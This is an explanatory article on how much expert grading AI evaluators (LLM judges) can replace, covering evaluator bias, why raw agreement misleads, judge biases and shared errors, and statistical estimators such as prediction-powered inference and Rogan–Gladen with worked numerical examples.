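# How much grading AI evaluators can save compared with ground-truth grading

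## What an AI evaluator is supposed to save

An AI evaluator, also called an LLM (large language model) judge or an autorater, is a model that grades another model's outputs. Developers use AI evaluators because grading by human experts is slow and expensive. Suppose a company has several thousand answers to medical questions from a new system and wants to know what share of them is good. Experts could read them all. A second model could grade them in an afternoon for a small fraction of the price, but it would make some mistakes. The company can use statistics to work out fairly exactly how much of the experts' work the model can take over if the final figure still has to be right.

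AI grading costs far less than expert grading. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues had experts compare AI deliverables with human ones, and a single comparison took over an hour on average. Their main results use nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model, which is about a working year of expert time if each one takes a separate hour. *Metric Match* (2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), by contrast, reports costs of $0.37 to $4.11 per thousand grades for three LLM judges. AI grading can cost more when the judge checks every rubric item separately, as in *PaperBench* (2025), where AI systems try to replicate research papers. That judge costs about $66 per submission, which is still far less than an expert costs.

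Expert grading is also hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of AI systems on executive decisions, lists among its limitations that a new group of experts would give different numbers, and that adding newer models becomes infeasible once the organisation loses access to the original experts.

### What counts as ground truth

A ground-truth grade is the costly verdict taken as correct for the purpose at hand. In the simplest case, it is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The answer key supplies it for a multiple-choice exam, and the outcome of a real test can supply it for code. For a legal memo, it can be one expert's verdict or the majority verdict of several. *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, takes the human majority as ground truth. By that standard, its autorater graded 3.8% of the criteria incorrectly.

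All of these can be wrong. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) asked annotators to check the reference answers of a question-answering dataset. The annotators judged only 73.5% of them correct. The researchers then reread 30 of the rejected answers and agreed with about 95% of the rejections.

Code tests can pass solutions that a project's maintainers would reject. SWE-bench Verified, a much-cited set of programming problems from open-source projects, scores a solution by running tests on it. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions for METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) and would have turned away about half of those that had passed. Tests may also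 reject solutions that work, because developers write them to validate one specific change, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out.

A test result is ground truth for whether code passes its tests, but it is only a cheap, error-prone proxy, like an AI grade, for whether a maintainer would merge the code. Any estimate of savings therefore depends on what counts as ground truth, and no statistical correction can fix a bad choice of ground truth.

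### Estimating a pass rate

The quantity to estimate is the pass rate, b, which is the share of a system's outputs that would pass ground-truth grading. Nobody observes b directly. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, treats an evaluation as an experiment whose result is a noisy estimate of an underlying quantity. The simplest estimate of b is the sample average, which is the share of passes among n randomly drawn outputs with ground-truth grades.

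An estimate can miss in two ways. Imagine repeating the whole exercise many times with fresh samples. Bias is the gap between b and the value around which the estimates centre. Variance measures how widely they scatter around that centre, and its square root, the standard error, expresses the scatter in the same units as the estimate. The average of ground-truth grades has no bias. Its standard error for pass/fail grades is

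√( b(1 − b) / n ).

With a reasonably large sample, about 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of their mean. This follows from the central limit theorem, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses to compute standard errors for language-model evaluations.

The n under the root is there because the variances of independent grades add up, so the sum of n grades has n times the variance of one grade. Dividing the sum by n to get an average divides the variance by n², which leaves 1/n of the variance of one grade. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it shrinks only with the square root of n. Halving the error takes four times as many grades, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. Evaluators need that precision more often than one would guess from published scores. When *evalci* re-analysed a public comparison of several models, a third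 of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

### An evaluator with known errors

Two numbers describe how an AI evaluator errs on a given system's outputs. Sensitivity, p, is the share of good outputs that the evaluator passes. Specificity, q, is the share of bad outputs that it fails. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates both from a calibration set of outputs graded by both a human and the AI. Together with b, p and q determine the joint distribution of the human and AI pass/fail grades.

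For a system with b = 0.8 and an evaluator with p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, the expected results for 1,000 outputs are as follows.

| | Evaluator passes | Evaluator fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Bad outputs | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

Agreement is the share of outputs on which the AI grade equals the ground-truth grade: bp + (1 − b)q = 0.72 + 0.14 = 0.86. Part of this 86% comes from the system rather than the evaluator, because an evaluator that passed every output without reading it would reach 80% here. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns of the same problem with judges that accept most answers.

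The evaluator passes 78% of the outputs, although 80% are good. The difference is the evaluator bias, the average AI grade minus the average ground-truth grade for one system:

(1 − b)(1 − q) − b(1 − p) = 0.06 − 0.08 = −0.02.

The bias is only two points because the 60 wrong passes nearly cancel the 80 wrong fails. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states that the raw share of passes is unbiased only for a perfect judge. Strictly, an imperfect judge's errors can also cancel exactly at one pass rate, which is 75% for this evaluator, but nobody can count on a system having that rate.

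Suppose the company has 200 outputs with both kinds of grade and 2,000 more with only an AI grade. The average of the 2,000 AI grades has a standard error of √(0.78 × 0.22 / 2,000), or 0.9 points. Two standard errors either side of 78% give a range of about 76.1% to 79.9%, which excludes the true value of 80%. More AI grades would narrow the range but not correct the bias. The 200 ground-truth grades give an unbiased estimate, but its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 points, so the corresponding range of about 74% to 86% is too wide to distinguish this system from one that is four points better.

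In this case the AI average would usually be closer to the truth. Its typical error, including both bias and scatter, is 2.2 points, compared with 2.8. But this advantage depends on the bias being small, and someone with only AI grades cannot tell whether it is. With the same p and q, if the system's true pass rate is 95%, the evaluator passes 87%, a bias of −8 points. If the true pass rate is 50%, it passes 60%, a bias of +10 points.

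### The efficiency factor

The aim is to get the precision of a large AI-graded sample without its bias. The usual method is prediction-powered inference, which averages the many AI grades and corrects the average with the error measured on the few outputs that also have ground-truth grades. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) defines an efficiency factor, τ, to measure how much such a method saves. It is the variance of the estimate from ground-truth grades alone, divided by the variance of the estimate that also uses AI grades, with the same number of ground-truth grades in both.

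Since variance is proportional to 1/n, τ is also how many times as many ground-truth grades one would need to get the same precision without the evaluator. If τ = 2, the company's 200 ground-truth grades with the evaluator give the same precision as 400 without it, and the standard error drops from 2.8 points to 2.0. The share of ground-truth grades saved is 1 − 1/τ, which is one half when τ = 2 and zero when τ = 1.

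The comparison makes sense only between unbiased estimates. The raw average of the 2,000 AI grades has about a ninth of the variance of the average of the 200 ground-truth grades, but this is not a ninefold saving because the variance does not include the AI average's two-point bias.

### Averages, rankings and single verdicts

People use AI evaluators to rank systems as well as to estimate a single system's pass rate. If the evaluator's bias is the same for every system, each score is off but the order is still right, as Dorner and colleagues note. But the bias usually differs from system to system. Suppose a rival system has a pass rate of 82%, but its writing style leads the evaluator to reject more of the outputs that should pass, so that sensitivity is 86% instead of 90%. The evaluator then passes about 76% of the rival's outputs and 78% of the weaker system's, so it ranks the weaker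 system higher.

Dorner and colleagues also prove an extreme version for questions with two possible answers. In it, an evaluator uses its own answers as the key to grade systems that get right everything it gets right, plus some questions it gets wrong. Each of those additional correct answers differs from the key and is marked wrong, so better systems score lower and the ranking is exactly reversed.

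Judging a single output differs from estimating an average because errors can't average out. In the running example, the evaluator fails 220 of every thousand outputs, and 80 of those are good, so more than a third of its rejections are wrong. About 8% of the outputs it passes are bad. Correcting the average doesn't change any of these individual grades. A company could therefore have an excellent estimate of its pass rate and still have no good reason to discard a particular answer because the evaluator failed it.

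### From word overlap to model judges

Researchers were measuring these savings before models were used as judges. In 2018 the cheap graders were automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which score a text by its word overlap with a reference text. Chaganty and colleagues collected 10,000 human judgments of summarisation and question-answering systems, at roughly $0.15 to $0.40 each, and measured how many of them a metric could replace. Their estimator averages the difference between the human judgment and a rescaled metric score, and is essentially the method now called prediction-powered inference. The ratio of variances, which they called "data efficiency" and which is the same quantity as τ, was between 1.08 and 1.15, a saving of 7 to 13% of the human judgments.

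They also worked out why it was so low. Let ρ be the correlation between the metric and the average human judgment across single outputs, and let γ be the noise between annotators, as a multiple of the real variation in quality between outputs. Then

data efficiency = (1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ).

For one question-answering system, the correlation was 0.31. With that task's γ of 0.95, the formula gives about 1.05. ROUGE was good at spotting bad answers but often failed to recognise good ones. Of 1,455 distinct answers, 815 were correct but scored below 0.5. Average ROUGE scores correlated well with average human scores across systems, so anyone who looked only at those averages would have expected far larger savings.

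Annotator noise also reduces the savings. They estimated that with the same metrics and noiseless annotators, the factor would have risen to between 1.42 and 1.69. Even without noise, a metric needs a correlation of about 0.71 with human judgments to halve the number required.

Language models seemed likely to provide that kind of correlation. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the practice of using them as graders in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, although they and others had tried it shortly before. They wrote 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six chatbots and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, vote on which of two answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties, the figures were 66% and 63%.

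Model judges then spread well beyond chatbot comparisons. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes how developers began using their verdicts as training rewards and to filter synthetic data. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines either treat the judge's output as ground truth or adjust it using rules of thumb. Patwardhan and colleagues are more careful about the automated grader they released for GDPval. It agrees with experts 66% of the time, while experts agree with each other 71% of the time, and they still do not consider it a full substitute for expert graders.

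Dorner and colleagues revisited the 2018 question for AI evaluators and found that when the evaluator is no more accurate than the system it grades, no unbiased method can cut the number of ground-truth grades needed by more than half.

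## Testing the evaluator: why agreement is the wrong number

Before the company relies on an AI evaluator, it has to find out how the evaluator errs on this system. It draws a random sample of the system's outputs, has both the experts and the evaluator grade each one, and counts the outputs in each of the four possible combinations of grades. For 200 outputs in the running example, the expected counts are as follows.

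| | Evaluator passes | Evaluator fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outputs | 144 | 16 | 160 |
| Bad outputs | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

The counts again give p = 144/160 = 0.9, q = 28/40 = 0.7, agreement of 172/200 = 86% and a bias of (156 − 160)/200, or −2 points. The evaluator passes a share μ = 156/200 = 0.78.

The table also gives the squared correlation between the two grades, ρ², which matters most for the savings. A correlation is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. Both grades are a pass with probability bp, so the covariance is bp − bμ. Because μ = bp + (1 − b)(1 − q), this simplifies to b(1 − b)(p + q − 1). The variances of the two grades are b(1 − b) and μ(1 − μ). Squaring the covariance and dividing by both variances gives

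ρ² = b(1 − b)(p + q − 1)² / ( μ(1 − μ) ).

In the running example, ρ² is 0.16 × 0.36 / 0.1716, or 0.34. With unlimited AI grades, ρ² is the share of ground-truth grades that the evaluator can save, as the next section explains. So an evaluator that agrees with the experts 86% of the time can replace only about a third of their grading.

### What high agreement leaves open

Agreement doesn't measure which way an evaluator's mistakes go. A wrong pass and a wrong fail lower agreement by the same amount but push the bias in opposite directions. Dorner and colleagues prove that when agreement is r, the bias can be as large as 1 − r in either direction. At 86% agreement, the bias could be as high as +14 points if every mistake is a wrong pass, or as low as −14 if every mistake is a wrong fail.

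An evaluator can agree with experts 86% of the time on each of two systems and still rank them in the wrong order. Suppose the systems' true pass rates are 70% and 85%, and the evaluator makes only wrong passes on the first and only wrong fails on the second. It then passes 84% of the first system's outputs and 71% of the second's. In general, agreement of r on both systems guarantees the right order only if their true pass rates differ by more than 2(1 − r). Leading systems are often just a few points apart. For a two-point gap, agreement would have to exceed 99% on both systems to guarantee the right order.

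This is a worst case. Most evaluators make both kinds of mistake, which partly cancel, as in the running example. But a developer who reports only agreement has given no evidence that they cancel.

An evaluator can also be unbiased and still worthless. Suppose it ignores the outputs and passes 80% of them at random, so that p = 0.8 and q = 0.2. If the system's pass rate is also 80%, agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 and the bias is zero, but p + q − 1 and ρ² are zero too. If both pass rates are 95%, agreement rises to 90.5%, and it approaches 100% as they do.

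Grades with no bias are of no use in this case because the company doesn't know the bias is zero. It has to estimate the bias from outputs with both kinds of grade, which Dorner and colleagues point out is as hard here as estimating the pass rate directly from the ground-truth grades.

Agreement and usefulness can move in opposite directions for the same evaluator. In the following figures, p stays at 0.9 and q at 0.7, and only the system changes.

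| System's pass rate | Agreement | Bias (points) | ρ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | +10 | 0.38 |
| 80% | 86% | −2 | 0.34 |
| 95% | 89% | −8 | 0.15 |

This evaluator recognises good outputs more reliably than bad ones, so agreement rises as the system improves, but ρ² falls by more than half. When 95% of the outputs are good, the evaluator marks 13% as failures, and almost three quarters of those are good.

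### Balanced agreement

A better single number is balanced agreement, the mean of p and q, which gives good and bad outputs equal weight however rare the bad ones are. It is 0.8 in the running example. For an evaluator that passes outputs at random it is 0.5, and it is also 0.5 for one that passes everything. Writing BA for balanced agreement, Dorner and colleagues prove that

4b(1 − b)(2BA − 1)² ≤ ρ² ≤ |2BA − 1|.

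The lower bound follows from the formula for ρ², because 2BA − 1 equals p + q − 1 and μ(1 − μ) is at most one quarter. In the running example the bounds are 0.23 and 0.60, and the actual value of 0.34 is closer to the lower one. The tested evaluators showed the same pattern. The upper bound doesn't depend on the pass rate, so you can use it to check a published evaluator quickly. If its balanced agreement is 0.6, it can't save more than 20% of the ground-truth grades on any system where that figure holds.

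Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the same measure for choosing between evaluators. In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 outputs violate a safety policy. One judge catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless outputs, while a rival catches 57% and clears 92%. The rival has the higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, because it clears more of the harmless outputs, which are the majority. The first judge has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75. They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, where the best judge was the one that ranked five systems best. Choosing by balanced accuracy found that judge 75% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy.

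The best judge for ranking systems isn't necessarily the one that saves the most ground-truth grades. In the safety example, both judges have a ρ² of about 0.18, calculated from the counts. In another of their examples, a cautious judge flags only 40 of 200 bad outputs but never flags a good one. Its balanced accuracy is slightly lower than the other judge's (0.60 against 0.61), but its ρ² is higher (0.17 against 0.12). Collot and colleagues acknowledge that correcting AI grades with ground truth saves much grading only when the correlation is high. Balanced accuracy is therefore useful for interpreting other people's accuracy figures, but a company with its own two-by-two table should calculate ρ² from it.

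### How a bad judge can rank well and a good one badly

The case for using balanced accuracy in ranking is that if an evaluator has the same p and q on two systems, the gap between their AI scores is p + q − 1 times the true gap. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, a ten-point difference shrinks to six points. As long as p + q is more than 1, the AI scores' gap has the same sign as the true gap, so with enough outputs the evaluator ranks the two systems correctly.

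Dorner and colleagues simulated a deliberately poor judge on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The judge chose the correct answer 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random, yet it ranked the models almost perfectly. With four options per question, a correct answer matches the judge's choice with probability 0.6 and a wrong one with probability 0.4/3, or about 0.13. The measured accuracy gaps between models therefore all shrink by the same factor, to about 47% of their true size, and detecting these smaller gaps takes more questions.

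Actual language models were more accurate than this judge but worse at ranking systems, because their errors were not random. In the extreme case, the exact reversal described earlier, an evaluator uses its own answers as the key to grade systems that are right wherever it is right. With two possible answers, the evaluator and such a system agree whenever the evaluator is right and whenever both are wrong, so the system's score is the evaluator's accuracy plus the system's error rate. If the evaluator is right 80% of the time, a system with 85% accuracy scores 95%, one with 90% accuracy scores 90%, and a perfect one scores 80%.

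To illustrate this on MMLU, Dorner and colleagues took Claude Sonnet's answers and corrected more and more of its mistakes, producing a series of fictitious models, each strictly better than the last. They then graded these models against GPT-4's answers, 84% of which are correct, and the resulting ranking was badly wrong. In a more realistic test, Llama-3-70B, with 79% accuracy, graded the top ten models on the July 2024 HELM leaderboard. This changed their order a great deal but did not fully reverse it. These models are old, so the figures do not apply to current evaluators, but the arithmetic still holds for any evaluator that shares most of its mistakes with the systems it grades.

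In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency among 71 models on HELM. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one, and it can't credit a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself. Models from the judge's own provider were often overrated the most. The paper recommends measuring errors against ground truth separately for each pair of judge and graded model, as the two-by-two table does.

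### What lowers the correlation in practice

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two causes of wrong verdicts. A judgment error occurs when the judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to assess an answer. A judgment bias occurs when something irrelevant to quality, such as length, changes the verdict. Either can lower ρ². For example, an evaluator biased toward long answers will pass some long bad outputs and fail some short good ones, which reduces both p and q.

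The size of these biases varies a lot between models. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges from 2024 and 2025 pairs of answers that deserved a tie, and measured how much more often each judge chose one kind of answer than the other, on a scale from −1 to 1. Position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first, affects only side-by-side comparisons and was at most 0.04. Length bias ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly preferred shorter answers. Formatting had the largest effect, with four of the five judges scoring 0.40 to 0.76 in favor of markdown over plain prose with the same content. Two people who looked at 30 of these pairs chose the markdown version only 57% of the time. The study used small sets of artificial pairs, and newer models have since replaced the judges, so its main lesson is that a company can't assume its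 own evaluator has the biases reported for another.

Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, is harder to measure because a strong model's outputs may deserve higher marks. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore defines it as how much more likely a judge is to favour its own inferior output than a similarly inferior one from another model. Almost 90% of the apparent self-preference in that work came from judges' difficulty assessing the answers, according to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

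Chae and her co-workers ran a test in which writing style couldn't affect the ratings. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each picked sets of story elements from a common list of 200 and then rated all the sets. Seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average marks. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, but nearly all the other judges also rated its sets among the best. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar marks.

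Labels still affected scores in Chae and colleagues' study. Sets scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt described them as the judge's own than when it attributed them to another model, whether or not the label was true. Developers can avoid this effect by not telling the evaluator which model produced an output. However, rating story elements is very different from grading medical answers, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work that still found a preference for the judge's own model family after adjusting for quality.

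Shared errors are harder to avoid. If the evaluator and the system have the same misconception, the evaluator passes the wrong outputs that the misconception produces. Suppose this reduces specificity in the running example from 0.7 to 0.4. Agreement drops only from 86% to 80%, but ρ² drops from 0.34 to 0.11.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They put 8,707 exam questions to 39 models, both with and without answer options. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and how closely its mistakes matched those of each of nine judges. Their similarity measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance between two independent models with the same accuracy. The judges then marked the free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer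 key.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, passed 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was right more often on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). With accuracy held constant, similarity and score still had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. Goel and colleagues note that this doesn't prove similarity causes the higher scores, because nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it less capable.

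They also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same trend. On HELM, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. If this trend has continued, switching to a more accurate evaluator will raise ρ² by less than its accuracy suggests, at least when the system under test has also improved.

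Shared errors also limit the benefit of adding more evaluators. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they carry about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding any number of judges at that correlation would raise this to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, but found stronger dependence among the most accurate frontier models, including those from different providers.

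Some of these shared errors may be problems with the ground truth. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that even two different kinds of judge make correlated errors, and that the correlation persists with the vendors' higher-tier models. Shared training, unwritten grading conventions, or disagreement among the human raters could explain this, and the data can't separate these causes. Before blaming the evaluator, a company should have a second expert review some of the outputs on which the evaluator and the first expert disagree.

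### How many double-graded outputs it takes

An estimate of ρ² from a small sample can be far off. The delta method, which approximates the error of a formula from the errors of its inputs, gives a standard error of about 1.16/√n for ρ² in the running example. The table below shows the ranges in which about 95% of estimates would fall.

| Double-graded outputs | Expected bad outputs | Range for q | Range for ρ² |
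|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0.42 to 0.98 | 0.01 to 0.66 |
| 200 | 40 | 0.56 to 0.84 | 0.17 to 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.64 to 0.76 | 0.26 to 0.41 |

The approximation is rough for 50 outputs, but a sample that small clearly can't distinguish a nearly worthless evaluator from one that would save well over half the experts' work. With 200 outputs, the company can be fairly confident that the evaluator helps, but the saving could be anywhere from about a sixth to a half. With 1,000 outputs, it has a usable estimate, but it has already paid for most of the grading it hoped to avoid.

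Most of the uncertainty comes from the bad outputs, because there are few of them and they alone determine q. Better systems produce fewer bad outputs, so testing the evaluator on them requires larger samples. At a pass rate of 95%, a sample of 200 contains about ten bad outputs, as many as a sample of 50 does in the running example.

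## Combining a few true grades with many AI grades

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the 200 double-graded outputs to correct the average of the 2,000 AI grades. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it under that name in *Science* in 2023, for researchers with few measurements and many machine-learning predictions.

To calculate it, take the average AI grade on the outputs that only the evaluator graded and call it A. On the double-graded outputs, take the average AI grade, A′, and the average ground-truth grade, S. The difference A′ − S is the measured evaluator bias. Subtract it from A:

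PPI estimate = A − (A′ − S).

Suppose the evaluator passes 1,562 of the 2,000 outputs, so A is 78.1%. Of the 200 double-graded outputs, the experts pass 157 and the evaluator passes 151, so S is 78.5% and A′ is 75.5%. The measured bias is −3 points, so the PPI estimate is 81.1%.

Rewriting the formula as S + (A − A′) makes it clearer why the method works. The evaluator passed a smaller share of the 200 outputs than of the 2,000, which suggests that the 200 happened to include fewer good outputs than usual. PPI therefore adds the 2.6-point gap to the experts' average. The evaluator's bias cancels because it is part of both A and A′.

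PPI is unbiased if both samples are random. A then has expected value μ, the share of all outputs that the evaluator would pass, and the measured bias A′ − S has expected value μ − b. The PPI estimate, A − (A′ − S), therefore has expected value μ − (μ − b) = b, however bad the evaluator is and however small the samples are.

### Why plain PPI saves so little here

Let s and a be the ground-truth grade and the AI grade of a single output, n the number of double-graded outputs and N the number graded only by the evaluator. The two samples are independent, so their variances add:

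Var(PPI) = Var(a)/N + Var(a − s)/n.

The first term is small when there are many AI grades. The second term replaces Var(s)/n, the variance of the experts' average. Plain PPI therefore helps only if the evaluator's error varies less from output to output than the ground-truth grade does.

For pass/fail grades, a − s is zero when the two grades agree and plus or minus one when they don't, so its variance is the disagreement rate minus the squared bias. In the running example this is 0.14 − 0.0004 = 0.1396, slightly below the 0.16 for Var(s). After adding 0.1716/2,000 for the AI average, the standard error is 2.80 points, compared with 2.83 for the experts' grades alone. The 2,000 AI grades therefore save about 2% of the experts' work, although a ρ² of 0.34 suggests a saving of about a third.

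Plain PPI can also be less precise than using the experts' grades alone. If the system's pass rate is 95% and the evaluator has the same p and q, the standard error is 2.4 points with plain PPI and 1.5 points with only the experts' grades.

### The tuning weight

Plain PPI adjusts the experts' average by the whole gap between A and A′, but the evaluator's mistakes cause part of that gap. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore multiply the adjustment by a tuning weight, λ:

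estimate = S + λ(A − A′).

With λ = 0 the AI grades drop out, and λ = 1 is plain PPI. A and A′ have the same expected value, so their difference is zero on average and the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. Only the variance changes:

V(λ) = Var(s)/n − 2λ Cov(s, a)/n + λ² Var(a)(1/n + 1/N).

This is a parabola in λ. Setting its derivative to zero gives the best weight,

λ* = [ Cov(s, a) / Var(a) ] × [ N / (N + n) ].

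The first factor is the slope of a regression of ground-truth grades on AI grades. With pass/fail grades, it equals the share of good outputs among those the evaluator passes minus the share among those it fails. In the running example these shares are 720/780 and 80/220, or 92% and 36%, so the slope is 0.56. When the evaluator passes one more output, the expected number of good outputs rises by only 0.56, so the estimate should move by less than a full output. The second factor, 2,000/2,200 or 0.91, allows for the sampling error in A. Their product is λ* = 0.51, and the estimate from the sample above becomes 78.5 + 0.51 × 2.6, or 79.8%.

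Putting λ* back into V(λ) and using ρ² = Cov(s, a)² / (Var(s) Var(a)) gives

Var = [ Var(s)/n ] × [ 1 − ρ²N/(N + n) ].

The second bracket is the share of the variance that remains. In the running example it is 1 − 0.34 × 0.91, or about 0.69, which brings the standard error down to 2.4 points. The efficiency factor τ is 1/0.69, or 1.44, so the 200 ground-truth grades now give the same precision as 288 would alone.

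As N grows, N/(N + n) approaches 1 and the efficiency factor approaches

τ = 1/(1 − ρ²).

The share of ground-truth grades saved, 1 − 1/τ, is then exactly ρ². Chaganty and colleagues' 2018 formula gives the same result when annotator noise is set to zero. For this evaluator the limit is 1.51, so even with unlimited AI grades, the 200 ground-truth grades would be worth only 301. The first 2,000 AI grades already provide most of that benefit.

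The company can estimate the covariance in λ* from the double-graded outputs and the variance of the AI grades from all 2,200. In the sample above, this gives a weight of 0.54 instead of 0.51, which changes the estimate by less than a tenth of a point. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that estimating λ this way doesn't reduce precision in large samples, so the tuned estimate is then at least as precise as one from the experts' grades alone. A useless evaluator gets a weight near zero. An evaluator that is wrong more often than chance gets a negative weight and can still be useful.

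Their simulations compare tuned PPI with plain PPI and labels alone. The true values have a variance of 1, and each prediction is the true value plus random noise. When the noise also has a variance of 1, plain PPI with unlimited predictions is exactly as precise as labels alone, because the prediction errors vary as much as the true values. The best weight on the predictions is then one half, which halves the estimate's variance. In the simulations, which used 10,000 predictions, tuned PPI clearly beat both alternatives at medium noise, performed much like plain PPI at low noise, and performed much like labels alone at high noise.

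The parabola is symmetric around λ*, so using the evaluator beats ignoring it only if λ is between 0 and 2λ*. In the running example, 2λ* is 1.02, so plain PPI, which uses λ = 1, is barely within this range.

### Correcting with the error rates instead

An older correction comes from epidemiology. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen showed how to estimate the prevalence of a disease from a screening test with known error rates. For an AI evaluator, solving μ = bp + (1 − b)(1 − q) for the pass rate gives

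b = (μ + q − 1) / (p + q − 1).

With the true values from the running example, this gives 0.48/0.6, or 80%, which is correct. In practice, the company replaces μ with A and estimates p and q from the double-graded outputs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends this estimator, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* lists it as noisy hypothesis testing.

Although the formula looks quite different from PPI, the two are closely related. If you apply it to the double-graded outputs themselves, with A′ in place of μ, it returns exactly S, because p and q come from the same outputs. Subtracting that result from the estimate for the larger sample gives

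Rogan–Gladen estimate = S + (A − A′) / (p + q − 1),

with the estimated values of p and q. So when the double-graded outputs are a random sample, Rogan–Gladen is the tuned PPI formula with a weight of 1/(p + q − 1).

The Rogan–Gladen weight, 1/(p + q − 1), is above 1 for any imperfect evaluator that does better than chance. The best weight is always below 1, because it is a difference between two shares multiplied by a factor below 1. Plain PPI, which uses a weight of 1, therefore gives such an evaluator too much weight, and Rogan–Gladen gives it even more. In the running example, the Rogan–Gladen weight is 1/0.6, or 1.67, more than three times the best weight. An evaluator close to guessing should get almost no weight, but Rogan–Gladen gives it a very large one because p + q − 1 is near zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that the estimate becomes unstable in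 this case.

The table compares the estimators on the running example. The third column uses the sample described above, and the last column gives the number of ground-truth grades needed to match each standard error without an evaluator.

| Estimator | Weight on AI grades | Estimate from the sample | Standard error (points) | Equivalent ground-truth grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth only | 0 | 78.5% | 2.8 | 200 |
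| Tuned PPI | 0.51 | 79.8% | 2.4 | 288 |
| Plain PPI | 1 | 81.1% | 2.8 | 204 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 82.8% | 4.3 | 88 |

All four rows use the same 200 ground-truth grades, and the last three also use the same AI grades. A poor choice of estimator can waste the AI grades, as plain PPI does here, or give a worse result than using the ground-truth grades alone. With Rogan–Gladen, the company pays for 200 expert grades and 2,000 AI grades but gets a result it could have had from 88 expert grades.

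### Expected grades and maximum likelihood

Another approach replaces each AI grade with the expected ground-truth grade given that AI grade. In the running example, a pass from the evaluator counts as 0.92 and a fail as 0.36. The company averages these values over all 2,200 outputs, then adds the average difference between the actual and expected grades on the double-graded outputs. Statisticians derive this estimator from the efficient influence function, which papers on AI evaluation often abbreviate to EIF. In the sample above, it gives 79.8%, the same as tuned PPI.

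Maximum likelihood instead chooses the values of b, p and q that make all the observed grades, including those on the AI-only outputs, as probable as possible. This assumes no more than PPI does, because these three numbers can describe any joint distribution of two pass/fail grades.

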